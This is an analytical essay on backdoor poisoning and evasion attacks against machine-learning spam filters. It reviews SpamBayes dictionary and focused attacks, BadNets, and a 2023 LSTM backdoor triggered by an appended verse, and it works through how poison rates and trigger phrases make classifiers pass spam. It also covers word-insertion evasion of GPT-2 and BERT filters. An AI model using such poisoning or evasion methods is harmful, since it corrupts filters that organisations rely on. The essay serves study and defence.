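# Backdoor poisoning of spam filters and the risk of machine-learning models obtained from others

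## How spam filters learn, and how they have been attacked

A spam filter sorts incoming messages into unwanted mail, or spam, and legitimate mail, or ham. Most modern filters rely mainly on a text classifier, a model that engineers train on a large collection of messages already labelled as spam or ham instead of writing a list of rules. Anyone who can interfere with the training can change what the filter does. Researchers call this interference poisoning.

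One kind of poisoning plants a backdoor, a rule hidden in the trained model that changes its output only when a particular word, phrase or other feature, called the trigger, is present. A filter with a backdoor sorts ordinary mail correctly but labels spam as legitimate when it contains the trigger. The danger is greatest for organisations that use a model someone else has trained, because they don't see the training. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg described the attack for image-recognition networks in *BadNets* (2017), and Roychoudhury and Veldanda applied it to a spam filter in 2023.

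### From a message to a spam score

SpamBayes, an open-source filter with over 700,000 downloads by 2008, shows the arithmetic of a text classifier in a simple form. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), set it out before attacking it. The filter splits each message into tokens, which are mostly words, and counts how many training messages of each kind contain each token. If the training set holds S spam and H ham messages, and s(w) and h(w) of them contain the token w, the raw spam score of that token is

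p(w) = (s(w)/S) / (s(w)/S + h(w)/H)

A token that occurs only in spam has a raw score of 1, and one that occurs only in ham has a raw score of 0. If the word "quarterly" appears in one of a mailbox's 5,000 spam messages and 20 of its 5,000 ham messages, its raw score is 1/21, or about 0.05, which is strong evidence of ham.

A handful of occurrences can mislead, so SpamBayes pulls the score of a rare token towards a default value x:

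f(w) = (k·x + n(w)·p(w)) / (k + n(w))

n(w) is the number of training messages that contain the token, and k sets how much weight the default gets. To judge a new message, the filter uses at most 150 tokens, those with scores furthest from 0.5, and ignores any that score between 0.4 and 0.6. It pools their scores into one message score between 0 and 1 using Fisher's method, a statistical procedure for combining independent pieces of evidence. With the default settings, SpamBayes labels a message ham if its score is at most 0.15, spam if it is above 0.9, and "unsure" if it is in between.

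Neural filters replace the counts with weights. Hotoğlu, Sen and Can (2025), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters*, describe the usual preparation: strip out punctuation, numbers, links and very common words, reduce the remaining words to their stems, give each word an integer, and pad the sequences to a common length. The first layer of the network turns each integer into a list of numbers (50 of them in several of the networks they built), and later layers combine these lists into a single output, the estimated probability of spam. At the start of training the weights in these layers carry no information about mail. Training adjusts them to make the total error on the labelled examples as small as possible:

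Θ* = the Θ that minimises Σ L(F(xᵢ; Θ), zᵢ)

Θ stands for all the weights, F(xᵢ; Θ) for the network's output on message i, zᵢ for that message's label, and L for a loss function, which is larger when the output is further from the label. The loss doesn't measure whether the labels are correct. If enough messages containing some odd phrase are labelled ham, weights that make the phrase count towards ham reduce the loss, just as weights based on genuine features do.

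Many developers skip most of this work by starting from a pre-trained model, which someone else has trained on a large body of text. They add a small output layer for the two labels and continue training the model on their own mail, a step called fine-tuning.

Spam filters rarely rely on a message's text alone. Kumaran (2022), a Google product manager, writes in *Understanding Gmail's spam filters* that Gmail also considers the sender's IP address and domain, whether bulk senders authenticate themselves, and what users do with the "spam" button. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (Salman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) describes similar checks for text messages. Operators inspect routing data and sending volume, and some also analyse content on their own systems. Apps on the phone may combine a text classifier with lists of suspect numbers and a check of the reputation of any link. A message that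 gets past the classifier may therefore still be blocked because of its link or its sender's address. The experiments described below mostly test the classifier alone, so their success rates do not measure how often spam would reach an inbox.

### Three different attacks

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, classifies attacks by the stage at which they occur and the damage they do. Three of its classes are relevant to spam filtering.

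In an evasion attack, the spammer rewrites a message until a filter trained on untampered data labels it ham. In availability poisoning, the attacker corrupts the training data so that the filter performs badly on messages in general and its owner stops using it. Backdoor poisoning also corrupts the training, but it affects only messages that contain the trigger. Vassilev and colleagues note that a backdoor attacker must control both the training data and the later test messages, to plant the trigger and then send it. They also observe that availability poisoning usually shows up in standard measures such as accuracy because it degrades them heavily. A backdoor can leave those measures unchanged.

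### Evasion: adding the right words

The oldest statistical trick spammers use is the "good word" attack, which pads a spam message with words typical of legitimate mail. In their review, Hotoğlu and colleagues highlight a 2005 study by Lowd and Meek, in which adding a fairly small number of words got about half of the previously blocked spam past two kinds of filter. Those filters treated a message as a bag of words, ignoring word order. One might expect a model that takes context into account to do better.

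Tang and Li (2025), in *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection*, tried the trick on GPT-2 and BERT, two language models that are small and old by current standards. They fine-tuned both on labelled email. On unaltered mail from the Enron collection, which has about 33,000 messages, half of them spam, the GPT-2 filter missed 0.91% of spam and the BERT filter missed 1.21%. Tang and Li then used a separate, much simpler classifier to find eleven words that strongly indicated ham in that collection. They inserted these words into the test spam, either as a bare string or worked into a sentence, without querying the two filters.

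Both filters missed all the spam when the trigger words were at the start of the message. When the trigger came after the first sentence, bare words made GPT-2 miss 33% of the Enron spam and BERT 35%, while a trigger sentence made them miss 50% and 38%. When it came at the end, the miss rates fell to between 2% and 5%. The pattern was similar on LingSpam, a smaller collection of academic mail, but its test portion had only about a hundred spam messages.

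The 100% result needs some care. Tang and Li cut every message to its first 32 tokens, and the tokenisers of these models break unusual words into several pieces. Eleven rare words at the front may have used up most of that space, in which case the filters received very little of the spam itself. Tang and Li attribute the effect of position to the way language models carry early context forward. Truncation alone could produce much the same pattern, since words placed late would often fall outside the 32 tokens and do nothing. The figures for insertion after the first sentence are probably the better guide, because there at least some of the original spam came first. (Tang and Li also report a "data poisoning" test, but in it they trained on one collection and tested on another. They did not tamper with any training data.)

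Evasion also works on products in current use. Salman and colleagues tested three phone filtering apps, three online spam-checking services, and openly available models from Hugging Face, a public repository. They sent the apps messages from a newly registered SIM card, so that no sending history could count against the messages. Every system missed more than 5% of the unaltered spam, and all were vulnerable to altered messages. When the researchers retrained their own models on altered spam, the models resisted the same type of alteration almost completely but resisted a structurally different type much less well.

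Consistent with this result, Hotoğlu, Sen and Can (2026) report in the journal version of their study of six neural filters that changes to words and sentences markedly increased the amount of missed spam. A spammer therefore does not need a backdoor to beat a text classifier. A backdoor is more convenient, though, because whoever planted it already knows which phrase will work and does not have to search for good words or alter the rest of the message.

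### Poisoning: the attacks on SpamBayes

Nelson and colleagues attacked the training process instead. They assumed an organisation that retrains SpamBayes periodically, say every week, on the mail its users receive, so an outsider can contribute training data just by sending email. They also assumed that the attacker could write any message body but not choose the headers, and that every attack message entered training correctly labelled as spam.

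An attacker under those restrictions can still teach the filter to mistake ham for spam, though not spam for ham. In the dictionary attack, the attacker sends messages containing a very large number of different words, so that the filter learns to associate ordinary words with spam. One version used the 98,568 words of an English spelling dictionary. Another used the 90,000 most frequent words in a collection of Usenet postings, which also included slang and common misspellings.

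The formula for p(w) shows why a few such messages suffice. In the earlier example, "quarterly" appeared in 20 ham messages and one spam message in a mailbox of 10,000. If an attacker adds 101 messages that all contain the word, it appears in 102 of 5,101 spam messages, or 2.0%, against 0.4% of ham, and its raw score rises from 0.05 to 0.83. The scores of very common ham words rise less, but a legitimate message also contains many uncommon words, and the attack raises all their scores at once.

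Adding 101 attack messages to a training set of 10,000, or about 1%, the Usenet version of the attack caused SpamBayes to misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. Nelson and colleagues judged that most users would gain nothing from keeping such a filter on. Once users switch it off, all the spam comes through, so a spammer can benefit from an attack that blocks legitimate mail. The researchers point out that the 1% figure somewhat understates the attack's size, because the messages are enormous. At 2% of the training set, the Usenet attack contained about 6.4 times as many tokens as all the original mail together, so an administrator who looked at message size would notice it.

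The focused attack targets a single message that the victim has not yet received. Nelson and colleagues give the example of a contractor who wants to hide a rival's bid and sends the victim spam containing the rival's company name, products and staff. The filter learns to associate those words with spam and sends the bid to the spam folder. The researchers took a clean mailbox of 5,000 messages, half of them spam, picked 20 legitimate emails at random as targets, and varied the share of each target's words that the attacker guessed. With 300 attack messages, guessing 30% of the words was enough to change the label of 60% of the targets. A well-informed attacker removed the target from the inbox 90% of the time. With 100 attack messages and half the words guessed, the filter misclassified the target 32% of the time. The paper describes the 300 messages as 16% of the original training mail,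 but 300 out of 5,000 is 6%.

Nelson and colleagues also tried two defences. The first, Reject On Negative Impact, tests each candidate message before adding it to the training set. It trains a small filter on 20 messages with and without the candidate, compares the errors on 50 others, repeats this five times with fresh samples, and discards the candidate if it clearly makes the filter less accurate. In a preliminary test, this caught every dictionary attack message and rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages. Each attack message reduced the number of ham messages the small filter labelled correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while ordinary spam never reduced it by more than 4.4, so a simple cut-off separated the two.

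The same defence failed against the focused attack because it checks messages already in the mailbox, while the attack targets a future email. A backdoor poses a similar difficulty, because the defender's sample is unlikely to contain messages with the trigger that activates it.

The second defence recalculated the cut-offs for "ham" and "spam" from the training data, on the theory that a dictionary attack raises all scores but keeps their order. With this defence, the filter no longer sent ham to the spam folder, but it marked nearly all spam as "unsure", even when attack messages made up only 1% of the mailbox.

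Nelson and colleagues considered an attacker who could only get messages labelled as spam. They remarked that attack messages labelled as ham could do more, including placing spam in a user's inbox, but they did not test this. Getting messages labelled as ham would be hard for an outsider who only sends email, but easy for someone who runs the training.

### BadNets: when the trainer is the attacker

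Training a large neural network is expensive, so many users hand the job to a cloud service or download a finished model. *BadNets*, by Gu and colleagues, examines this situation. Its threat model has two parties, a user and a trainer. The user specifies the network's structure, sends it to the trainer with the training data, and receives the trained weights. Because the user does not fully trust the trainer, they run an acceptance test on messages or images held back from training, and accept the model if its accuracy reaches a target a*. The target might come from experience, from a simpler model trained in-house, or from the contract.

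A malicious trainer has two goals. The model must reach a* on held-out data that the trainer has never seen, or the user will reject it. And on inputs that contain the trigger, its output must differ from what an honestly trained model would give. The trainer may do anything to the training process: add examples, change labels, adjust settings, or even write the weights in by hand. The one thing the trainer cannot do is alter the structure of the network, since the user chose it. There is no room to bolt on a separate trigger detector, and the same weights have to do both jobs. (Gu and colleagues also consider a user who downloads a tampered model and fine-tunes it for a new task.)

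Each goal has its own measure. For a spam filter they are:

clean accuracy = (test messages without the trigger that the model labels correctly) / (all test messages without the trigger)

attack success rate = (spam messages with the trigger that the model labels ham) / (all spam messages with the trigger)

A backdoor succeeds when both are high. The acceptance test measures only clean accuracy.

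Gu and colleagues first tried the attack on handwritten digits. They copied a random portion of the training images, added a trigger to the copies (in the simplest case one bright pixel in the bottom right corner), gave the copies the labels they wanted, and trained a standard network on the enlarged set. They first made the network read one digit as another when the trigger was present, and tested all 90 pairs of digits. Error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than for a network trained only on the original images (the clean network), and in some cases it was lower. On images with the trigger, the network gave the attacker's chosen digit at least 99.91% of the time. In a harder version, the trigger made the network read every digit as the next one up. The attack succeeded on more than 99% of triggered images, and average error on clean images was 0.48%, compared with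 0.50% for the clean network. The attack still worked when triggered images made up only 10% of the training images.

The next experiment used 8,612 photographs of US traffic signs and a network that sorts signs into stop, speed-limit and warning signs. The trigger was a sticker about the size of a Post-it note, showing a yellow square, a bomb or a flower. The attacker wanted the network to classify stop signs with the sticker as speed-limit signs.

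| Measure (%) | Honest network | Yellow square | Bomb | Flower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy, clean signs | 90.0 | 89.3 | 87.1 | 90.2 |
| Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs | 88.3 | 82.9 | 76.3 | 84.7 |
| Stop signs with sticker labelled speed limit | not tested | 90.3 | 94.2 | 93.7 |

Gu and colleagues also stuck a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled the stop sign a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

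BadNets describes the backdoored networks' average accuracy on clean images as comparable to the honest network's and good enough to pass validation. That is fair for the yellow square and the flower. But in the network backdoored with the bomb sticker, accuracy dropped by 12 points on clean speed-limit signs, the class into which the attack pushes stop signs. A user who checked each class separately and had an honest model for comparison might have become suspicious.

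The attack success rate should also be compared with an honestly trained model's results on the same inputs. In another version of the experiment, the yellow square was meant to make the network mislabel any sign at random. Accuracy on signs with the sticker fell to 1.3%. The honest network's accuracy was also lower with the sticker, at 82.0% compared with 90.0% without it, so the sticker itself caused a small part of the drop. In spam filtering, a trigger can have a much larger effect without a backdoor. Tang and Li's inserted words made unpoisoned filters miss every spam message that contained them. A high attack success rate is therefore evidence of a backdoor only if an honestly trained filter catches the same messages.

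## The 2023 experiment on a spam filter

In *Application of BadNets in Spam Filters*, Roychoudhury and Veldanda (2023) applied the BadNets attack, previously used on images, to email. They presented the work at ASTRIDE 2023, a workshop on private and secure data management. They wanted to know whether a phrase at the end of a message could make a spam filter misclassify it, as a yellow sticker had made a traffic-sign network misclassify a stop sign.

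The experiment's threat model closely follows the one in BadNets. The attacker trains the filter, and the user checks only its accuracy on clean mail before deploying it. This attacker is much stronger than the one in the SpamBayes attacks, who could only send mail that entered training labelled as spam. Here the attacker edits the training messages directly and chooses their labels, and so can teach the filter to treat spam as ham.

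### The mail

The messages came from the public mail corpus of SpamAssassin, an open-source spam filter. The corpus holds 6,047 messages from the early 2000s, about 31% of them spam. Of the 4,150 ham messages, 3,900 are "easy" and 250 are "hard", meaning that they resemble spam in their HTML, coloured text or phrasing. The maintainer drew the mail from public forums, newsletters and personal correspondence whose senders knew it might become public, so the ham is not much like business mail. The labels are good but not perfect, and in 2005 the maintainer removed a legitimate message from the spam folder.

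Roychoudhury and Veldanda excluded what they call null samples, a term they don't define, and kept 1,045 spam and 4,031 ham messages. This removed 852 of the 1,897 spam messages (45%) but only 119 of the 4,150 ham messages (3%). A difference this large is unlikely to be random. Perhaps their software extracted no text from messages written entirely in HTML, which were more common in spam. The loss was avoidable. *Reddit Community Signals as a Supplementary Domain-Reputation Feature in Spam Classification* (2026) used a version of the same corpus that still had about 1,660 spam messages after cleaning (29.7% of 5,582). The missing spam probably has little bearing on whether a network can learn a trigger phrase, but the accuracy figures describe a selected part of the corpus.

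After the cleaning, spam made up about 21% of the mail, so a filter that labelled every message ham would be about 79% accurate. That is the baseline for judging an accuracy in the high nineties.

Roychoudhury and Veldanda used 70% of the messages for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing. That gives roughly 731 spam and 2,822 ham messages for training, and 157 spam and 604 or 605 ham messages for testing. They put no triggers in the validation set, which they used to choose the network's settings and decide when to stop training.

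### The phrase and the flipped label

Many people end their emails with a quotation, so a quotation makes an inconspicuous trigger. Roychoudhury and Veldanda tried a joke verse, "Roses are red, my screen is blue, I think I deleted, Sys32", and Blaise Pascal's apology for writing a long letter because he lacked the time to write a short one, with his name after it. They trained and tested separate models for each.

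To poison the training set, they appended the phrase to some of the spam messages and changed those messages' labels from spam to ham. For example, a message advertising cheap loans kept its whole text, with a verse added at the end, but was labeled as legitimate mail. They did not add the phrase to any training ham. For the test, they appended it to every spam message and, as a separate check, to every ham message.

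All the mail, including the trigger verse, then went through the usual text cleaning. The verse would come out as something like "rose red screen blue think delet sys", without the commas, the capitals or the "32". The network could therefore learn only a short run of word stems, so a spammer could have changed the verse's punctuation without weakening the trigger.

### The network

The filter was a long short-term memory network, or LSTM, a type of neural network that processes a text one word at a time and carries a memory forward from word to word. Dai and Chen (2019), in *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems*, who had earlier planted a trigger sentence in a classifier of film reviews, set out the equations. The central one updates the memory c at word t:

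cₜ = fₜ · cₜ₋₁ + iₜ · gₜ

Here gₜ is new information computed from the current word and the network's previous output. The "forget gate" fₜ sets how much of the old memory stays, and the "input gate" iₜ sets how much of the new information enters. Both are numbers between 0 and 1. A third gate controls how much of the memory passes into the output. The network computes all three gates from the current word and the previous output, using weights it learns in training. An LSTM can therefore keep information from a few important words across many irrelevant ones.

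Roychoudhury and Veldanda's network accepted messages of up to 2,000 tokens and had a vocabulary of up to 17,470 words. An embedding layer turned each word into a list of numbers, and an LSTM layer processed the message both forwards and backwards. A pooling layer kept only the largest values from neighbouring positions, and a layer of 20 units led to the output, a probability of spam. Most messages would have fitted within the 2,000-token limit, so the truncation that makes Tang and Li's results harder to interpret is unlikely to matter here.

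The researchers tried nine combinations of learning rate and batch size. They trained the final models for at most 30 passes through the data, stopping early when validation results no longer improved. The clean models' validation accuracy levelled off at about 97% after three passes.

### What the models did

Roychoudhury and Veldanda trained clean models on the original data and backdoored models on the poisoned data, then tested them all on the same kinds of mail. Each figure is an average over repeated runs, reported with its spread.

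| Result on test mail (%) | Verse: clean model | Verse: backdoored model | Pascal: clean model | Pascal: backdoored model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 97.44 ± 0.83 | 97.90 ± 0.18 | 97.18 ± 0.28 | 97.90 ± 0.37 |
| Spam with the phrase labelled ham | 12.10 ± 6.31 | 100.0 ± 0.00 | 24.53 ± 4.96 | 99.36 ± 0.00 |
| Ham with the phrase labelled ham | 99.00 ± 0.70 | 100.0 ± 0.00 | 99.59 ± 0.12 | 99.91 ± 0.12 |

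The filter had 97.9% clean accuracy, so a user who ran an acceptance test would have seen nothing wrong. Yet it let through all the spam that ended with the verse and all but one of the spam messages that ended with the Pascal quotation.

Roychoudhury and Veldanda describe the backdoored models as performing "comparably, if not better" on normal mail. The results support "comparably" but not "better". The backdoored models' advantage was between three and six messages out of about 761, which is within the margin of about 1.1 percentage points either way that comes from chance in the choice of test messages. The two clean models also differed from each other, at 97.44% and 97.18%, and this difference is noise unrelated to the triggers, because their training data contained neither phrase.

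Average accuracy can hide damage to one class, as it did for the speed-limit signs in one of the BadNets experiments. The error counts show no such damage here, so a user who checked spam and ham separately would still have found nothing to object to. In the verse experiment, the clean model missed 9 of the 157 ordinary spam messages and the backdoored model missed 11. In the Pascal experiment, the number of missed messages fell from 14 to 8. The number of ham messages wrongly labelled spam fell from 10 to 4 in the verse experiment and rose from 7 to 8 in the Pascal experiment.

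The small number of test messages also makes the attack success rates imprecise. With 157 spam messages, 99.36% means one failure, so the gap between 100% and 99.36% is no evidence that the verse is the better trigger. Even a score of 100% doesn't show that a backdoor always works, because one that failed on 2% of all spam would still get through 157 messages without a failure about one time in 24.

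The reported averages also appear to come from two trials per trigger, although Roychoudhury and Veldanda state that they ran five. An average of 24.53% of 157 messages is 38.5 messages, and the average of five whole numbers can't end in .5. Two runs with 33 and 44 missed messages would give the reported average and the reported spread of 4.96. For the verse, two runs with 12 and 26 missed messages reproduce the reported 12.10 and 6.31. The other figures in the table fit two runs as well. This is an inference from rounded percentages, and it doesn't cast doubt on the main effect, which is far too large to be an accident of two runs. But it does mean that the ± figures carry little information and can't show how often an attempt to plant the backdoor would fail.

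### How much of the effect is the backdoor?

The clean models missed more spam when either phrase was present, although neither phrase had appeared in their training data. In the verse experiment, the clean model missed 9 of 157 spam messages without any phrase and an average of 19 with the verse at the end. In the Pascal experiment, the number rose from 14 to 38.5. Roychoudhury and Veldanda treat these rates as the expected failure rates of a model that wasn't trained on the trigger. Adding either phrase is also a small evasion attack, of the same kind as the good-word attack.

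The results on legitimate mail agree with this. Roychoudhury and Veldanda conclude that adding the phrases to ham "does not alter the model's prediction", but the number of ham messages the clean models mislabelled fell from about 10 to 6 with the verse, and from about 7 to 2 or 3 with the Pascal quotation. These counts are too small to prove much alone, but both phrases move messages towards ham, as they did with spam.

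Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, proposed a correction for exactly this problem. They subtract the clean model's attack success rate from the backdoored model's, on the same triggered messages:

attack success rate difference = | success rate on backdoored model − success rate on clean model |

For some attacks the correction makes a large difference. Shen and colleagues used a writing style as the trigger, rewriting film-review sentences as poetry. The attack succeeded on 93% of the sentences with a backdoored model, but also on 79% with a clean one, so most of the apparent success came from the rewriting. When the triggers were inserted words, the backdoored models gave the attacker's label to 100% of texts and the clean models to only 8% to 9%.

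The spam experiment's results are much closer to those for the inserted words. The backdoored model's rate exceeds the clean model's by 87.9 percentage points for the verse and 74.8 for the Pascal quotation. Shen and colleagues call an overestimate significant when the clean model's rate is more than a quarter of the backdoored model's. The ratio is 0.12 for the verse and 0.247 for the Pascal quotation. The second ratio is just under the threshold, and would be above it on the inferred run with 44 missed messages.

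The figures below show the division as message counts. They are averages, based on the assumption that a clean model that misses a spam message without the phrase also misses it with the phrase.

| Out of 157 test spam messages | Verse | Pascal quotation |
|---|---|---|
| Clean model misses them even without the phrase | 9 | 14 |
| Clean model misses them once the phrase is there | 10 | 24.5 |
| Only the backdoored model misses them | 138 | 117.5 |
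| Backdoored model still catches them | 0 | 1 |

The poisoning therefore accounts for about 88% of the test spam in one experiment and 75% in the other, which is still a very strong backdoor. The headline figures of 100% and 99.36% are correct as the share of spam that gets through, but they overstate the effect of the tampering, by about a quarter of the headline figure for the Pascal quotation.

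### How much of the training data was poisoned?

Roychoudhury and Veldanda describe the poison rate in two ways. They first write that they poisoned 10% of the clean training data, and a few lines later that they poisoned 10% of the spam in the training set and none of the ham.

The two descriptions imply very different numbers of relabelled messages. Ten per cent of all 3,553 training messages is 355. If all of these were spam, the attacker would have relabelled nearly half of the spam in the training set. Ten per cent of the training spam is 73 messages, or about 2% of the whole training set. The second description is more specific and fits the results better, since a model trained with half its spam mislabelled might miss more ordinary spam, and these models didn't.

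Even 2% isn't quite certain. In the paper's threat model, the attacker trains on the clean and poisoned data together. If that means the original training set plus a complete poisoned copy of it, the 73 messages would be about 1% of the total. Anyone who cites the experiment for "a 10% poison rate" should at least say that this most likely means 10% of the spam.

The smaller number is more worrying for a defender, because someone skimming several thousand messages could miss 73 altered ones. However, all 73 end with the same sentence, so a search for repeated text would find them quickly.

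### What the experiment left open

Some of the gaps would have been easy to fill. Roychoudhury and Veldanda had two backdoored models and two phrases, but they report no results for the verse on the model trained with the Pascal quotation, or for the quotation on the model trained with the verse. Without those results, it is hard to know whether the network learned the particular phrase or learned, in part, that a literary flourish at the end of a message means ham. They also didn't try half the phrase, a few of its words in another order, or the phrase at the top of the message. These tests would show how easily ordinary mail could trigger the backdoor by accident, and how close a defender's guess would need to be to the exact phrase.

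They describe the poison rate as a setting the attacker tunes, but report only one value. Dai and Chen's earlier work suggests that a lower rate would be enough. They inserted their trigger sentence at random positions in film reviews, and the attack succeeded about 95% of the time with 1% of all training texts poisoned. That experiment also used an LSTM, but it had 10,000 training reviews, so 1% was 100 texts, more than the 73 spam messages here. Neither experiment shows whether 10 or 20 messages would be enough for a spam filter of this size.

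The age of the mail limits the accuracy figures more than it limits the findings about the backdoor. In its guide *Cleaning a Mail Corpus*, the SpamAssassin project asks people who supply mail for tuning its filter to avoid spam more than two months old. The spam in this corpus was about twenty years old when Roychoudhury and Veldanda used it. Many other researchers have used the same corpus, including Hotoğlu and colleagues for their evasion attacks. *AURA* (2026), a study of email threat detection, includes it among eight collections of training mail.

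Toth, Gruschka and Bisztray (2026), in *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid*, argue that such old collections no longer reflect the quality of writing in modern malicious mail. They cite a study in which conventional classifiers trained on old corpora lost up to 40 percentage points of accuracy on phishing messages written by a language model. A filter trained like the one in the 2023 experiment could therefore fail an acceptance test on a company's current mail, with or without a backdoor. There is no obvious reason why newer mail would prevent the attack, because the link between phrase and label doesn't depend on the rest of the message. However, the experiment used no modern mail, so it didn't test this.

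The experiment also did not include a transformer, the type of network behind BERT and current language models. Shen and colleagues got their results with inserted words on BERT, so transformers can acquire a word-based backdoor, at least when they classify film reviews or offensive posts. The experiment tested a text classifier by itself, whereas a full mail system has other checks that the trigger phrase would not affect.

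Roychoudhury and Veldanda tested no defence. They say that an earlier study of SpamBayes proposed defences that stopped the attack every time, but this is true only of the dictionary attack.

### Who is exposed

Roychoudhury and Veldanda don't think the attack matters much for the largest mail providers. Google and Microsoft have the resources to train the filters for Gmail and Outlook themselves, so they don't have to trust an outside trainer. The researchers think the risk is to smaller businesses that can't afford this and outsource part of the work. Some of these businesses buy filtering as a cloud service. Others train their own model but get the data from public corpora or outside partners, and someone could add the trigger to that data before the business receives it.

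This is a reasonable judgement about incentives and resources, but they offer no survey of what small businesses use and no case of a tampered filter in service. The distinction between large and small organisations may also be less sharp than it looks. On their account, an organisation is protected if it controls both the training and the data, but training a model in-house secures only the training. Roychoudhury and Veldanda changed only the training messages and their labels to produce the backdoored models. A data supplier without access to the model could have made the same change, but could not have adjusted the poison rate and checked the result before delivery.

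## How a classifier learns the trigger

An attacker who poisons a spam filter doesn't have to program the backdoor. Ordinary training produces it, because learning the phrase lowers the loss.

For example, suppose a mailbox holds 1,000 ham and 300 spam messages. An attacker adds the same six-word phrase to 30 of the spam messages and relabels them as ham. Partway through training, the filter can already tell spam from ham by the usual words but gives the phrase no weight. It assigns a 95% probability to each message's true class.

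Classifiers commonly use a loss equal to the negative logarithm of the probability they assign to the training label. The filter assigns 95% to the label of each of the 1,270 untouched messages, so each adds −ln 0.95, or about 0.05, to the total loss, and together they add 65. The 30 relabelled messages still resemble spam, so the filter assigns their new label only 5%. Each adds −ln 0.05, or about 3, for a total of 90. The relabelled messages are therefore 2.3% of the mailbox but account for 58% of the loss.

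Training could reduce that figure by making words such as "loan" count less towards spam, but this would raise the loss on the 270 spam messages that kept their label. Giving weight to the phrase doesn't raise the loss on other messages, since none of them contain it. The phrase always predicts ham in this training set, which makes it a very good feature. The confidentiality notice at the foot of a company's own emails, which is not a backdoor, would be a good feature for the same reason.

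*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues that, without further assumptions, the line between a trigger and a natural feature is "largely artificial". The paper assumes that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. A feature is strong here if adding one more example that contains it changes the trained model a lot.

### A worked example with naive Bayes

Naive Bayes is an older type of classifier, related to SpamBayes, that learns by counting words, so the effect of the poisoning can be worked out by hand. It starts with the ratio of ham to spam in the training set and multiplies it by one factor for each word in the message, as if the words were independent of each other. With logarithms the factors become a sum:

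log-odds of ham = ln(P(ham) / P(spam)) + Σ ln(P(w | ham) / P(w | spam))

P(w | ham) is the share of ham messages that contain the word w. A positive total means ham and a negative total means spam.

After the poisoning, the mailbox has 1,030 messages labelled ham and 270 labelled spam. Assume that the six words of the phrase occur nowhere else. Each of them then appears in 30 ham messages and no spam. A count of zero would make the ratio infinite, so naive Bayes normally uses add-one smoothing, which adds two imaginary messages to each class, one with the word and one without it:

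P(w | ham) = (30 + 1) / (1,030 + 2) = 31/1,032 ≈ 0.0300

P(w | spam) = (0 + 1) / (270 + 2) = 1/272 ≈ 0.0037

Each word is about 8.2 times as likely to appear in ham as in spam, which adds 2.1 to the log-odds of ham. The six words together add 12.6, a factor of roughly 300,000. If a message without the phrase has 20,000 to 1 odds of being spam (a log-odds of −9.9), adding the phrase raises it to +2.7 and the message passes as ham. The filter still catches spam that starts below −12.6.

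The scores of messages without the phrase barely change. The share of messages labelled ham has risen slightly, which adds 0.13 to every message's log-odds of being ham. In the version of naive Bayes that also counts missing words, the absence of the phrase's six words subtracts 0.16, so the two changes nearly cancel.

The poisoning also weakens every typical spam word as evidence of spam. Suppose "loan" appeared in 60 of the 300 spam messages and 5 of the 1,000 ham messages, and 6 of the 30 relabelled messages contain it. Its evidence for spam falls from 3.5 to 2.9 because more messages labelled ham now contain the word. Naive Bayes counts each word separately, so it cannot attribute the 30 wrong labels to the trigger phrase alone.

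It also can't distinguish the phrase from its parts. Each of the six words adds 2.1, so any three add 6.3, in any order. A naive Bayes filter with this backdoor would let through some spam that contained a few of the words by chance.

### What a neural network can learn instead

A neural network can respond to the combination. If n is the number of the six words present in a message, a single unit that computes

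h = max(0, n − 5)

outputs 1 when all six are there and 0 when any is missing. A large weight from this unit to the "ham" output gives the attacker the whole effect of the phrase and gives its separate words none. The words typical of spam can keep their full weight, since the unit accounts for the relabelled messages. This may be why the networks in the 2023 experiment caught about as much ordinary spam with the backdoor as without it.

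A network doesn't have to learn the exact trigger. The poisoned training set contains no spam with only half the phrase in it, so a unit that fires on three of the words would reduce the loss just as well. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports "near-trigger accuracy", the share of prompts with a similar but different trigger on which the model behaves normally. It stayed high, so those language models had learned something close to the exact trigger.

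Gu and colleagues examined their image networks to find how they detect the trigger. In the network that classified each digit as the next one up, some first-layer filters appeared to serve only to detect the bright pixel or pattern in the corner. A filter is a small grid of weights that the network slides across the image to look for one local feature. The traffic-sign networks had no such filters. Gu and colleagues suggest that these networks build up their detector over several layers because signs, and the stickers on them, appear in photographs at many sizes and angles.

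Gu and colleagues found neurons that respond to the trigger, a sticker, in a trained traffic-sign classifier. In the last layer that extracts visual features, they compared each neuron's average output on clean signs with its average output on signs with the sticker. Three groups of neurons were active only when the sticker was present, and the sticker did not affect the others. This comparison shows only that these neurons' activity is correlated with the trigger. Gu and colleagues got better evidence of the neurons' role by multiplying their input weights in a network that they then retrained on Swedish signs. Accuracy on signs with the sticker fell sharply. Accuracy on clean signs also fell, but more gradually, so detecting the trigger and recognizing clean signs were not completely separate.

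Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, derive a detector of this kind mathematically. They use two classes of points scattered by Gaussian noise. The attacker takes a fraction π of one class, moves those points a distance α in a fixed direction, and flips their labels. In terms of a spam filter, π is the poison rate as a share of spam only, and α is how conspicuous the trigger is. The classifier is

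f(x) = w·x + (β/2)(u·x)² + c

The first term is an ordinary linear classifier. The squared term depends on how far a point lies along the direction u, and β sets its strength. Training on clean data makes β zero, but training on poisoned data makes it negative, so the squared term pushes any point far out in the trigger's direction towards the attacker's label. The loss of clean accuracy is of order π², which is very small when π is small.

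The squared term makes the attack easier. To reach a given success rate, an attacker needs a trigger strength proportional to 1/√π against a linear classifier, but only to 1/π^¼ against the classifier with the squared term. With a hundredth as much poison, the trigger must be ten times as strong against the linear classifier and about three times as strong against the other. In simulations based on handwritten digits, with π at 1% and the same trigger, the attack succeeded 97% of the time with the squared term and 15% without it.

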